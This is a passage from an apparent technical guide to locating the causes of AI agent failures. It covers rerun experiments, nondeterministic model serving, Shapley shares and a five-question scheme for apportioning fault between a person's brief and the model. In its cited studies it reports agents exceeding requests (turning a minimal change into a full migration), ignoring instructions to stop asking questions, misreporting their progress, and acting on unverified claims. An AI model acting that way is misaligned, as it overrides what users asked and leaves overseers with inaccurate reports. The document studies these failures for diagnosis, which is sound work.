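Some failures don't begin at a single step. In a gradual failure, several weak decisions may each be defensible but together use up the time or lead the work in a poor direction. Rahman and colleagues found that gradual failures made up half of the failed software runs, 43% of the failed computer-use runs and 28% of the failed science runs. A judge asked for "the step where it went wrong" in such a run will probably still give a number. The TRAVERSE prompt lets a judge answer −1 if every step is correct, but using −1 for a gradual failure would give it the same answer as a flawless run. A better prompt would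 also let the judge say that the run failed without a single origin and list the steps that contributed.

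## Testing a suspected cause by running the task again

Reading a log can only suggest a cause. To test it, an investigator can return the agent to the moment before the suspected step, change one thing, and see whether the task now succeeds. A single success isn't enough, because agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt with nothing changed. The rerun test therefore compares success rates with and without the change.

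### How the test works

1. Restore the agent's input, files and accounts to their state just before the suspected step.
2. Change one thing, such as a sentence in the brief, a tool's result or the agent's action.
3. Let the same agent continue without help until it finishes, and check the outcome.
4. Repeat this many times.
5. Run the task equally often from the same point with nothing changed.

If s₁ of n₁ changed reruns succeed and s₀ of n₀ unchanged reruns succeed, the estimated effect of the change is

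s₁/n₁ − s₀/n₀

This estimates κ, the causal contribution that Hu and colleagues defined and that no log contains.

The unchanged reruns have to start from the same step as the changed ones. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a simulated back office for an online shop and collected 62 runs in which agents had mishandled refunds or product recalls. They kept only failures that rarely succeeded by chance when rerun. Only 3.5% of unchanged reruns succeeded when restarted at the first irreversible action, such as a refund, compared with 27.7% when restarted at random steps. An investigator who compared changed reruns from random steps with unchanged reruns from the irreversible action could therefore overstate a repair's effect by about 24 percentage points.

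There are two ways to run the task "unchanged". Canale and Soulis make the agent repeat its original action and let only the later steps vary, which measures how often the agent recovers from that action. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) has the agent make the suspected choice again from the same input, which also measures how often it chooses wrongly. If the invoice agent picks the right quarter in a fifth of fresh attempts, Shah's method might give a baseline success rate of 20%, while repeating the wrong selection might give almost zero.

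Redoing an early step also redoes every later one, so a harmless early step can appear to matter. Reruns from step 2 of the invoice run would sometimes succeed, but only because they also redo step 4. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a new choice still clearly changes the outcome.

### Why one rerun proves little

If 20% of unchanged reruns succeed, a useless repair will seem to work one time in five. Someone who tries three useless repairs has a 49% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.8³).

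Variation of this size is common. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated each of 54 successful runs of multi-agent systems three times with the same settings. More than half of the repeats failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 in another.

Averages over many tasks hide much of the variation between identical runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a set of 500 software tasks. The overall score differed by only 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical attempts. An investigator has just one task, and results on a single task vary more. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 11.5% of 980 coding tasks passed in one of two equivalent runs and failed in the other.

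Even with the temperature set to 0, so that the model always picks the token with the highest score, a rerun can give a different output. Both WatchPoint and Luan and colleagues used that setting. The scores can change when the additions used to compute them happen in a different order, because computers round after each addition. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

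Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoRun* that a server processes many customers' requests in one batch, and the order in which it adds numbers depends on the batch's size. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different token scores depending on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost tied, the difference can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects everything it writes afterwards. Willison (2025) quotes a Thinking Machines Lab post that identifies varying load as the main reason hosted models give inconsistent answers. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens.

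The server is only one source of variation. The table adapts a classification from *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) to the invoice run.

| Source | Example | How to control it |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | The agent words its plan differently | Fix the settings and the random seed |
| Model server | Other customers' requests change the batch | Run the model on a controlled server; rarely possible with a hosted model |
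| Building the input | The harness retrieves a different help page | Reuse the recorded input |
| Harness | A slow reply triggers a retry | Keep the same version, rules and timing |
| Tools and outside systems | A customer pays an invoice between reruns | Use snapshots or recorded replies |

Some agents are much more consistent. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer tasks five times each and got the same score all five times on 48 of them. Consistent failures are the easiest to test, because almost any success after a change is informative.

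If most unchanged reruns succeed, the original failure was largely bad luck, and searching that run for a cause is likely to turn up a false one. Canale and Soulis looked for repeatable failures by a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, and found only three in 210 attempts. The agent then succeeded in 60% to 80% of unchanged reruns of those three.

### Making a model's output repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab showed that a server can remove the variation caused by batching if it always adds numbers in the same order. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the lab got 1,000 identical outputs from the model Qwen3-8B. The method added about 61.5% overhead, which the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, later reduced to about 34%.

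CoRun gets the same result with less slowdown by padding every batch to a fixed size, so the server can keep its faster arithmetic. In one test with 32 simultaneous requests, generating a token for each took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with a fixed order of addition and 32.6 with CoRun. The guarantee covers only reruns with the same model, hardware and software. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the rest of the serving system, including the scheduler and the memory that stores earlier text, must also behave consistently.

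*LLM-42* (2026) reports that people use deterministic serving mainly for debugging and verification, possibly because of its cost. Its main value to an investigator is that it can reproduce a failure exactly. But one rerun is still not enough to test a suspected cause, because any edit to the brief gives the model a new input, and even an edit with no useful content might happen to lead the agent to a better result. The investigator would still have to try several random seeds or wordings, even with a perfectly repeatable model.

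### Restoring the rest of the world

A rerun is a fair comparison only if the restored state matches the original. Canale and Soulis replay every recorded action in their simulated shop and check that every result is byte-for-byte identical before changing anything. Luan and colleagues restart the agents and feed them recorded replies from models and tools up to the chosen point, stopping if an agent makes a request that doesn't match the record. This reproduced the original failure 81% of the time, compared with 68% for restarting the whole task. The advantage grew from about 10 percentage points when the replay reused two or three recorded events to 26 points when it reused nine or more.

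Recorded replies are not enough once the agent makes a new request. If a corrected agent looks up April's invoices and the original agent never did, the log contains no reply to that request. The tools then have to be live or realistically simulated, and live tools can change. In one of the replays by Luan and colleagues, Wikipedia returned a "too many requests" error for a request it had answered in the original run.

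Some actions are unsafe to repeat. The invoice agents prepared 87 letters, so 80 reruns on the real system could send nearly 7,000 letters to customers. For the reruns, the firm needs a copy of its accounts and a mail system that stores letters without sending them. Shah's method replaces tools that have real side effects with imitations for the same reason.

People are harder to restore to their earlier state than databases. A manager who knows about the mistake can't approve the summary again as if seeing it for the first time. The simplest solution is to replace the manager with a stand-in that approves everything, but then the test can't show whether the approval was a cause.

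### Systems that debug by intervention

Researchers have automated much of this procedure. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to suggest a possible mistake for each plan the agents tried, then edits the plan or an instruction and reruns the task from that point three times. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces single steps with slightly edited versions. SymTrace (Luan and colleagues) looks for symptoms such as repeated actions or broken constraints and adds a repair instruction where it finds one. In ReplayRCA, a diagnosing model reads the failed run and chooses one replacement action, but it cannot send the agent a message.

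| System | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DoVer | Having the model criticise its finished answer | 18% to 28% of edited attempts succeeded on web and general tasks; 49% on mathematics |
| CausalFlow | Having the model criticise or rewrite its answer | Repaired 43% of 1,299 failures |
| SymTrace | One replay from a random step or the last step; up to three full restarts | Repaired 20% of 536 failures, against 4%, 1% and 7% |
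| ReplayRCA | The agent's original action, replayed at the same step | The best model, Grok 4.7, raised success by 51 points |

These results aren't comparable, because the tasks and the standards of proof differ. CausalFlow counts a step as responsible if any of three replacements leads to success, which can easily happen by luck. In three of its four sets of tasks, it also has a model predict the outcome instead of running the task again. On programming tasks, where it did run the code, it repaired 41% of failures. Asking a model to refine its whole answer repaired 80%, but with larger edits.

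DoVer treats a suspected cause as confirmed if at least two of three reruns succeed after an edit. If 20% of reruns succeeded without any edit, a useless edit would pass this test about 10% of the time, and only 15% to 16% of edits passed on the harder tasks. The real baseline may be much lower than 20%. Luan and colleagues gave Magentic-One, the agent system in those experiments, up to three full restarts on similar tasks with a different model, and it recovered from only 9% of its failures. Measuring how often DoVer's own runs succeed without an edit would show how many passes to expect by chance.

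SymTrace provides better evidence that a targeted change helps, because its comparisons include replays with an intervention at the wrong place. Its advantage could come from choosing a better step or from giving a better instruction, and the experiment didn't separate these two explanations.

A failed repair doesn't always rule out the suspected cause. In 29% to 67% of DoVer's tests, depending on the tasks, the result was inconclusive, often because the agent didn't carry out the edited instruction. In one case, the agent was told to jump to the bottom of a web page but had no tool for doing so. After Ma and colleagues added that tool and improved the handling of PDFs, DoVer solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

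A rerun can also pass an automatic check without correcting the original mistake. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over a ten-year period. The agents that Luan and colleagues tested couldn't extract the weather records, but in one full restart they answered 30% based on general historical patterns, and the check accepted it. Investigators should therefore check whether the repaired run avoids the original mistake, as well as whether its answer is right.

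Reruns of one ReplayRCA failure succeeded at different rates depending on the repair. The agent had compensated a customer for late deliveries, but its email was missing or incomplete. Nine of the 13 diagnosing models replaced the email at step 43, and four or five of five reruns then succeeded, compared with one of five without the change. Two others had the agent look up an order at step 34, and three of five reruns succeeded, compared with none without the change. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund at step 42, and no reruns succeeded, compared with three without the change. These rates are rough because each repair had only five reruns, but the benchmark averages them over 62 failures.

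A model that is good at naming the step where a run went wrong won't necessarily repair it well. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often with the other models about that step, but its repairs ranked eighth when Canale and Soulis scored them. The differences between models were too small to establish a firm order, however. When Chen and colleagues let a diagnosing agent rerun parts of a task, its accuracy at naming the labelled step rose only from 30.3% to 33.3%.

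Some failures contain no wrong action to replace. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) used replay to look for the first database change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Most of the failures had no such change, because the agent had left something out. To test the suspected cause of such a failure, an investigator has to add the missing action and run the task again.

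### The invoice run as a two-by-two experiment

The accountant blames the vague brief, and the manager blames the agent's misreading. Testing each repair separately would miss how the two repairs interact, so the firm needs four sets of reruns: no repair, each repair alone, and both together.

In this invented experiment, each set has 20 reruns, and every rerun starts just before step 4 on a copy of the accounts. The clarified brief reads "close the invoices from last quarter, February to April". To correct the misreading, the engineer replaces the agent's selection with the right invoices. In reruns without this correction, the agent makes its own choice at step 4. A rerun succeeds if the agents close the right invoices and address letters to the right customers.

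| | Agent chooses for itself | Misreading corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Original brief | 4 of 20 (20%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Clarified brief | 16 of 20 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |

Clarifying the brief alone raises success by 60 points, and correcting the misreading alone raises it by 55. Doing both raises it by only 70 points, rather than 115, because the two repairs prevent many of the same failures. Clarifying the brief after correcting the misreading therefore adds just 15 points.

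The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, deals with the overlap by averaging over the order of the repairs. If the brief comes first, it gains 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. If it comes second, it gains 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15. Its share is

½(0.60 + 0.15) = 0.375

The misreading's share is the average of its gains when it comes first (0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55) and second (0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10):

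½(0.55 + 0.10) = 0.325

The two shares add up to 0.70, the total gain. With more causes, the calculation averages over every possible order, which soon requires many reruns, so Shah's program samples some of the orders instead. Shah tested it on an artificial model in which two steps jointly caused a failure and a third was irrelevant. The program gave the two causes shares of 0.44 and 0.45, and the irrelevant step a share of about 0.

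Twenty reruns are too few to show that the brief mattered more than the misreading. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate (Wilson's method) is 58% to 92% with the clarified brief and 53% to 89% with the corrected misreading. With two causes, the difference between the Shapley shares equals the difference between the two single-repair success rates, which is 5 points here. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about 21 points in favour of the misreading to about 30 points in favour of the brief.

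The number of reruns the firm needs depends on the question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each set needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Fewer than ten reruns per set can distinguish 80% from 20%, so the firm can easily show that clarifying the brief helps. Distinguishing 80% from 75% takes about 1,090 reruns per set. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (*Identical Runs, Different Results*, 2026) faced the same problem when they ran six combinations of coding agent and model 52 times each on one task. They estimated that distinguishing the agents would take about 39 to 113 runs of each, and comparisons based on three runs put the weaker combination ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

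Providers can update hosted models without notice, so the firm should alternate between the four sets. Otherwise it could mistake the effect of an update for the effect of the repair.

### When either repair would have worked

Both repairs helped, so the experiment supports both the accountant and the manager. Canale and Soulis describe the same ambiguity in an agent that skips a policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the refund could save the run, and they accept either when scoring. Ma and colleagues also found that several repairs could each fix the same failure.

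Philosophers and computer scientists have studied such cases as questions of actual causation, meaning what caused a particular event. By the simplest test, something is a cause if the event would not have happened without it. If 20% counts as failure and 75% or more as success, both the vague brief and the misreading pass that test, because removing either one prevents the wrong letters.

The simple test fails when either of two faults would cause the failure alone. Suppose the agent picked the wrong quarter and the customer address file was also out of date, so the letters would have gone to the wrong people anyway. Correcting only one fault leaves the letters wrong, so testing one repair at a time would suggest that neither fault was a cause. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's 2005 definition of causation, which Bonagiri and colleagues name as an inspiration for CausalFlow, lets the investigator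 change other facts before testing a suspected cause. With the address file corrected, the result depends on the quarter, so the wrong quarter counts as a cause. The outdated address file counts as a cause for the same reason. The definition has further conditions that exclude irrelevant facts.

Hana Chockler and Halpern built a measure of responsibility on this definition in 2004. If k is the smallest number of other facts that must change before the outcome depends on a cause, the cause's degree of responsibility is

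1/(k + 1)

In an 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch sides before a given voter's vote became decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each member of the majority has a responsibility of 1. The numbers don't have to add up to 1, so they can't be read as percentages of the cause.

This measure adds information that the Shapley shares leave out. The table compares two simplified cases in which each repair either always works or never works.

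| | Either repair is enough | Both repairs are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Success with no repair, one repair, both | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Effect of each repair alone | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley share of each cause | ½ | ½ |
| Degree of responsibility of each cause | 1 | ½ |

The shares are identical in both cases, but in the first the firm can choose the cheaper repair, while in the second it needs both. The invoice run resembles the first case. The second may also be common, since Wang and colleagues found an independent second fault in more than a third of their failed runs. It is therefore worth including a set of reruns with both repairs, even when neither works alone.

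These answers depend on which facts the investigator allows to vary. The stand-in approves every summary, so the test can't show that the manager's approval was a cause, however careless it was. To test the approval, the investigator could add dates to the summary and ask managers who don't know about the mistake whether they would approve it.

Clarifying the brief also changes the task, because the agent no longer has to work out which quarter the manager meant. The 80% success rate shows that the agent can usually follow dates when it has them, but not that the original wording was unreasonable. A smaller change, such as "the firm's last quarter", would better test whether the wording misled the agent, because the agent would still have to find the dates. The firm could also try adding an uninformative sentence of the same length as the clarification to check whether extra text alone affects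 the result.

A causal share doesn't measure blame. The brief's share would be 0.375 whether the firm had told managers to always give dates or promised them that the agent would look the dates up. Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person could have expected to bear given what they believed before acting, and reruns can't measure those beliefs.

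## Deciding whether the instruction or the model was at fault

The reruns of the invoice task suggest that either repair would usually have prevented the wrong letters, but they don't show who was at fault. To decide fault, an investigator has to go back to the first mistake and ask the same questions in the same order every time. Otherwise, when a run has both a vague brief and a careless reading, the investigator can easily put all the blame on whichever problem they notice first.

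### Five questions

Wang and colleagues sorted the origins of their 95 failed runs into seven categories: specification (a defective brief), fabrication, integration and decision (three kinds of reasoning fault), interface (faults in tools), environment (faults in outside systems) and coordination (faults in handoffs). The questions below lead to one of these seven verdicts, or to an eighth for cases where the record doesn't contain enough evidence to decide.

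| | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was the brief wrong or incomplete on a point that mattered? | Go to 2 | Go to 3 |
| 2 | Could the agent have known better, from context or by asking? | Note the gap in the brief and go to 3 | Specification fault |
| 3 | Was evidence against the agent's choice in its input? | Go to 4 | Go to 4, but count only an invented fact or a failure to look against the model |
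| 4 | Did the agent invent a fact, misread or drop one, or choose badly on good information? | Fabrication, integration fault or decision fault | Go to 5 |
| 5 | Did a tool, an outside system or a handoff fail? | Interface, environment or coordination fault | Cannot determine |

A gap in the brief matters only if different ways of filling it would produce different results. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real programming session in which a developer asked "could we paginate?" and the agent made the page load more items as the reader scrolled. The developer then had to ask how to get to the next page. The gap mattered because numbered pages and endless scrolling are different designs. Another developer asked for a minimal change to one database column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration. That request left nothing important open,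 so an investigator can rule out the brief and examine the agent.

A brief can also be complete but wrong. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) describe a simulated airline customer who asked for four bags instead of three and named the wrong reservation. They blamed the customer because the agent had followed explicit instructions and couldn't have known how many bags the customer was supposed to request.

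In another of Kantharuban and Mueller's cases, a customer claimed that the airline had cancelled a flight, and the agent cancelled the booking and promised a refund without checking the flight's status. They blamed the agent, which could have checked. What an agent could have known depends on the files, tools and people it could reach at the time. Asking someone counts only if a person was available to answer and the brief allowed questions.

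The third question covers only what was in the agent's input when it made the choice. Of the 68 failed runs in which Wang and colleagues found evidence against the error, only 32 contained that evidence when the agent first went wrong. In the other 36, it arrived later. Ignoring the later evidence may have been a separate mistake, but that evidence can't show that the original choice was unreasonable.

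The kinds of reasoning fault need different repairs. In some fabrications, an agent passed a placeholder such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" to a tool, which then reported success. An integration fault can look like caution. One airline agent in Kantharuban and Mueller's study kept asking a customer for a friend's date of birth, although it had already retrieved a profile that contained it. In a decision fault, the agent has the facts right but acts wrongly on them. A shop agent correctly told a customer that an exchange was final, then transferred the customer to a human as soon as the customer objected. Integration faults may take longer to surface. In the runs from Who&When, the symptom appeared a median of 8.5 steps after an integration fault, compared with 5 after a fabrication and 6 after a decision fault.

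The question about tools and handoffs comes last because a failure there clears the model of fault only if the model had no sign of it. If an agent receives an error message and continues as if the call had worked, it has ignored an observation, whatever was wrong with the tool. The search for crashes still comes before all five questions.

By this scheme, the model's reasoning was at fault in 75 of the 95 runs.

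| Origin | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 40 | 42% |
| Fabrication | 25 | 26% |
| Integration | 10 | 11% |
| Coordination | 8 | 8% |
| Interface | 7 | 7% |
| Specification | 4 | 4% |
| Environment | 1 | 1% |

Claude rated its confidence as high for only 38 of these labels. Wang and colleagues found the kind of origin hardest to label, and they expect that a human check could change some of the labels.

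An agent's failure to ask a question is weak evidence that the person's brief was vague. In 12 of the runs, the agents should have asked for clarification and didn't. The error began with a faulty handoff in 5 of those runs, a bad decision in 4, and a defective brief in only 2.

### Shared and undetermined verdicts

"Shared" is the right verdict when the instruction and the model's action were both wrong given the information available, and both contributed to the failure. Suppose a manager gives an agent the wrong customer number, and the agent sees a different customer's name on the account but closes it anyway. The manager should have checked the number, and the agent should have stopped when it saw the name, so the firm has two faults to fix. Investigators shouldn't choose "shared" just because they disagree, since they may have evidence for only one fault.

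How often investigators find shared fault depends partly on the form they fill in. Wang and colleagues provided a separate entry for a second, independent fault and recorded a second fault in more than a third of the runs, including 8 where it was a harness fault. Tang and colleagues told their coders to prefer a single cause and allowed two at most, and the coders assigned two in only 6% of cases. The studies covered different kinds of work, but the instructions to coders probably account for much of the difference.

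"Cannot determine" means that the record lacks information needed for a verdict. Tang and colleagues told their coders to choose it rather than speculate about a model's training or internal state, and it was their second most common answer, at 26.9%. It was especially common when the agent had written faulty code (49.5%) or misreported its own progress (48.2%). In those cases, a conversation can show that something failed without showing the project files or commands that would explain why.

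An undetermined verdict is more useful if it names the missing evidence. If the verdict is "Cannot determine, because the log doesn't contain the input at step 4", the firm knows what to record next time. A verdict can also be undetermined on only part of the question. An investigator may be sure that the model was at fault but not whether it misread a page or disregarded it.

### The verdict on the invoices

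The brief was incomplete because it didn't specify which meaning of "last quarter" applied, and the two meanings select different invoices. But the agent could have found out which was right. The help page with the firm's dates was still in its input, and the manager was available to ask, as the quick approval later showed.

The model was therefore at fault at step 4, most likely through an integration fault, since it dropped an observation it had just made. Calling it a fabrication is also defensible, because the date range has no recorded source. It would be a decision fault if the agent had taken the page into account and concluded that the manager meant the calendar quarter, which its one line of written reasoning doesn't rule out.

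No tool failed, and the agent had already chosen the wrong invoices when it left the dates out of its note to the correspondence agent. The approval was a separate decision based on different information, so the verdict on step 4 doesn't rule out fault in the approval.

The accountant is right that the brief had a gap, but a gap isn't necessarily a human judgement error. Colleagues who knew the firm's calendar would have understood "last quarter", and the manager could expect an agent with access to the help page to look it up. If the firm had told managers to always give dates, leaving them out would have been an error, and the manager and the agent would share the fault.

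Small changes to the facts would produce different verdicts.

| Change to the case | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could not look up the firm's quarters, and nobody could answer questions | Specification fault | The agent could not have known |
| The manager asked for "January to March" by mistake | Specification fault | The agent had no reason to doubt explicit dates |
| The help page itself gave January to March | Environment fault | The agent relied on the firm's own information |
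| The harness had dropped the help page before step 4 | Shared | The harness lost the dates, and the agent guessed instead of opening the page again |
| The log did not keep the input at step 4 | Cannot determine | Nobody can tell whether the agent still had the dates |

### How often the person is at fault

Studies that count human and model faults report very different shares of each. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to act as customers of an online shop whose agent ran on GPT-4o. Each participant received written requests to pass on to the agent, such as returning an item or changing an order. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with these people and 45 with language models playing the customers, matched for difficulty. They blamed the user in 62.2% of the human conversations and 40.0%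 of the simulated ones. Because the samples are small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide, from about 2 to 42 percentage points.

Kantharuban and Mueller analysed 483 conversations between real people and an agent running on GPT-5.2, on shop and airline tasks. GPT-5.6 Terra assigned blame for the failures, using categories that a researcher had refined over three batches of 100 failures. It attributed 21% of the failures to users. When the same agent dealt with simulated users, the share attributed to users ranged from 9% to 94%, depending on which model played the user and how it was given a personality.

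Kantharuban and Mueller's success rates also give a rough idea of the agent's share. The agent succeeded in 61% of the human conversations, or 75% after they excluded the failures caused by users and by the test environment. If a is the proportion of all conversations that failed through the agent's fault, then

0.61 / (0.61 + a) = 0.75

and a is about 0.20, or roughly half of the failures. That leaves about a quarter for the environment, which includes conversations that hit a length limit.

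Tang and colleagues collected 20,574 sessions in which developers used coding agents for real work. Most sessions with a recorded agent used Cursor or Claude Code. The researchers found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. GPT-5.4 attributed 15.4% of these episodes to an underspecified instruction and 36.5% to the agent's failure to follow a clear one.

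| Study | Cases | Person or brief | Agent | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seshadri and colleagues, real people | 45 failed conversations | 62.2% | 24.5% | Both 11.1%; other 2.2% |
| Seshadri and colleagues, simulated users | 45 failed conversations | 40.0% | 48.9% | Both 2.2%; other 8.9% |
| Kantharuban and Mueller, real people | Failures among 483 conversations | 21% | About half | About a quarter |
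| Tang and colleagues | 16,118 episodes of pushback | 15.4% | 36.5% ignored a clear instruction; 2.4% to 11.1% for each of four other causes | Cannot determine 26.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | 95 failed runs with no people taking part | 4% | 79% | Tools, systems and handoffs 17% |

The tasks explain part of the gap. In the shop experiment, a conversation succeeded only if the database ended in one exact state and the agent's replies contained all the required information, so a participant who forgot a scripted request had made an error. A real shopper who doesn't mention something may not want it, so this kind of user error is less common in ordinary life. The runs studied by Wang and colleagues had the opposite bias. Their briefs were mostly test questions written to have a definite answer, and nobody took part after the start, which left few opportunities for human error.

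Tang and colleagues could count only problems that developers complained about in the conversation. A developer who realises that an instruction was vague may rewrite it without complaining, so the problem isn't counted. Suppose that vague instructions and ignored instructions cause equal numbers of problems, but developers complain about 40% of the problems caused by vague instructions and 80% of those caused by ignored ones. Vague instructions would then account for a third of the complaints instead of half. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that developers are more likely to object when an agent breaks an explicit rule than when it makes a small coding error they can fix themselves.

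The researchers also discarded 13,778 of the 29,896 episodes that GPT-5.4 had first extracted, because the conversation didn't support the claim. In some of these, GPT-5.4 had faulted an agent for not asking first, although the developer had never objected to that. The researchers were right to remove them from a study of complaints, but someone who believes a competent agent asks first would have counted at least some of them as agent faults.

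Reviewers looking at the same failures can reach different results if they use different rules for assigning fault. In a hypothetical set of 100 failures, the agent ignored a clear brief in 20 and a tool failed in another 20. The brief was vague in the remaining 60. In 50 of those the agent could have looked up the answer or asked, and in 10 it had no way to know. A reviewer who blames people for every vague brief would attribute 60 failures to them, while one who blames people only when the agent could not have known would attribute 10.

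Something like this probably explains much of the difference between the two studies of real customers. GPT-5.2 is stronger than GPT-4o, and if it only made fewer errors, users should have caused a larger share of the remaining failures, but their share was about a third as large. A stronger agent may recover from more user mistakes, but the two teams also seem to have applied different standards. Seshadri and colleagues link the high share of user errors to ambiguity, misunderstandings and partial compliance. Kantharuban and Mueller blamed the agent when it acted on a customer's false claim without checking.

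Even people who follow the same labelling rules often disagree about what caused a problem. In Tang and colleagues' study, two researchers independently labelled 100 episodes. They chose exactly the same cause or causes in only 65% of them, but agreed on whether the problem had been resolved in 92%. GPT-5.4 matched their final, agreed labels for cause 72% of the time. When it judged causes in a separate prompt, it gave the same answer as when it had judged them together with the other labels in only 61% of cases.

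A firm can learn more from having two people separately answer the five questions about each of its own failures than from these studies, which it shouldn't use to estimate how often its managers are to blame. If the two people disagree, the first question they answer differently shows whether they disagree about the facts or about what people should expect from an agent.

### Who should close a gap in the brief

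Disagreements about expectations are mostly about the second question, especially whether an agent that could have asked should count as one that could have known. One view is that the person is responsible for writing a clear brief. The manager already knew the dates and could have added them in a few words, whereas an agent has to notice that something is missing before it can look it up or ask. Questions also interrupt the person, who may have delegated the task to save time.

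The opposing view is that a competent agent asks or checks, as a good employee would. Nobody can write a complete brief, partly because some gaps appear only after the work has begun. A customer who wants to exchange a shirt for a larger size may not know that the larger size is out of stock. The agent discovers the problem first, so it is in a better position to raise it.

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents handle such gaps. Its 516 tasks take place in nine simulated apps, including shopping, music and payments, and were made by altering tasks that an agent could complete alone. Some leave out a detail, such as which of several recent shirt purchases the user wants to return. Others are impossible as written, or include a condition that requires the user's approval, such as a price increase. Only a simulated user has the missing information, and it reveals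 that information only in answer to a relevant question.

The researchers ran GPT-5.5 under three conditions.

| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The agent could ask the user | 41.8% |
| The agent received all the missing information at the start | 78.1% |
| The user refused to give any information | 12.8% |

The 41.8% also required the agent to have asked every necessary question, so it is a slightly stricter measure than the other two.

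In this experiment, complete information nearly doubled the success rate, which supports asking people for better briefs. But the agent could have obtained every missing fact by asking, so someone who expects agents to ask would blame the agent for the same failures. The experiment shows how much the missing information matters, but it doesn't determine whether the person should have included it or the agent should have asked for it.

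It does show that agents were bad at asking questions. In failed runs, they asked only 37% to 40% of the necessary questions, and fewer than half of the questions they asked were necessary. Some agents didn't notice that information was missing. Others noticed but invented an answer, asked a question too vague to be useful, or got a good answer and then forgot an earlier requirement. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, completed 48.6% of the tasks. Newer models may do better, but a firm shouldn't assume that an agent will ask questions just because it can.

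Every task in that benchmark needed a question, so an agent that always asked would have an advantage it wouldn't have in an office. Real users sometimes object to questions. Tang and colleagues found agents that kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them to stop, and they classed this as breaking an explicit instruction. If a brief forbids questions, its writer should take responsibility for any missing information that the agent could only have got by asking.

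A person may also give the agent false information, or let it carry on with a false assumption. In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for styles of user behaviour that would make agents fail while leaving the task solvable. Some simulated users revealed very little at a time, and others didn't correct the agent's assumptions. Both behaviours often led agents to trust the user's reports without verifying them. Success rates fell in all 28 combinations of agent and type of work, by a median of 22.9 percentage points.

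People then reviewed 150 of the failures without knowing which condition they came from. They judged that the task had remained valid in 148 and found an identifiable agent error in 143. This is good evidence that an awkward user doesn't excuse an agent's mistake, but it doesn't show that agents cause 95% of failures with awkward users, because Xie and colleagues had already excluded the conversations in which the user's behaviour broke the task. The size of the effect also depended on which model played the user. On telephone-support tasks, the drop shrank from 25.3 points to less than 5 when other models played the same characters.

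A solvable task can still be unreasonably hard. If a customer reveals one fact at a time and never corrects misunderstandings, a careful human clerk might fail too. It would be fairer to judge the model by whether a competent clerk with the same tools would have checked. People can test this by giving the conversation to several clerks who don't know how it ended.

Holding users responsible for clear wording is also a problem because an agent may understand some people better than others. In the shop experiment, Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after they controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. An investigator who attributes such failures to unclear users will record a weakness of the agent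 as human error.

Neither view works well as a fixed rule. It makes more sense to compare the cost of a question with the cost of a wrong guess. If p is the chance that the guess is wrong, L is the resulting loss and c is the cost of asking, the agent should ask when

p × L > c

Suppose a careful reader would see a 10% chance that "last quarter" didn't mean the calendar quarter, and correcting the wrong invoices and letters would take ten hours. The expected loss is one hour, so a question that takes the manager one minute to answer is clearly worth asking. A wrong guess about the letters' font might take a few seconds to fix, so the agent should just choose one. The investigator should use the doubt that a careful reader would have had. Otherwise, an agent could escape responsibility by carelessly missing the ambiguity.

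The same comparison applies to the person writing the brief. Adding "February to April" would have taken the manager a few seconds, but on 12 May the manager had no reason to think it necessary. A manager who knows that the agents failed 16 out of 20 reruns with the original wording, and still writes "last quarter", is making a human judgement error, even if the agent makes the same mistake again.

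## Mistakes made by the people who approve, review and grade

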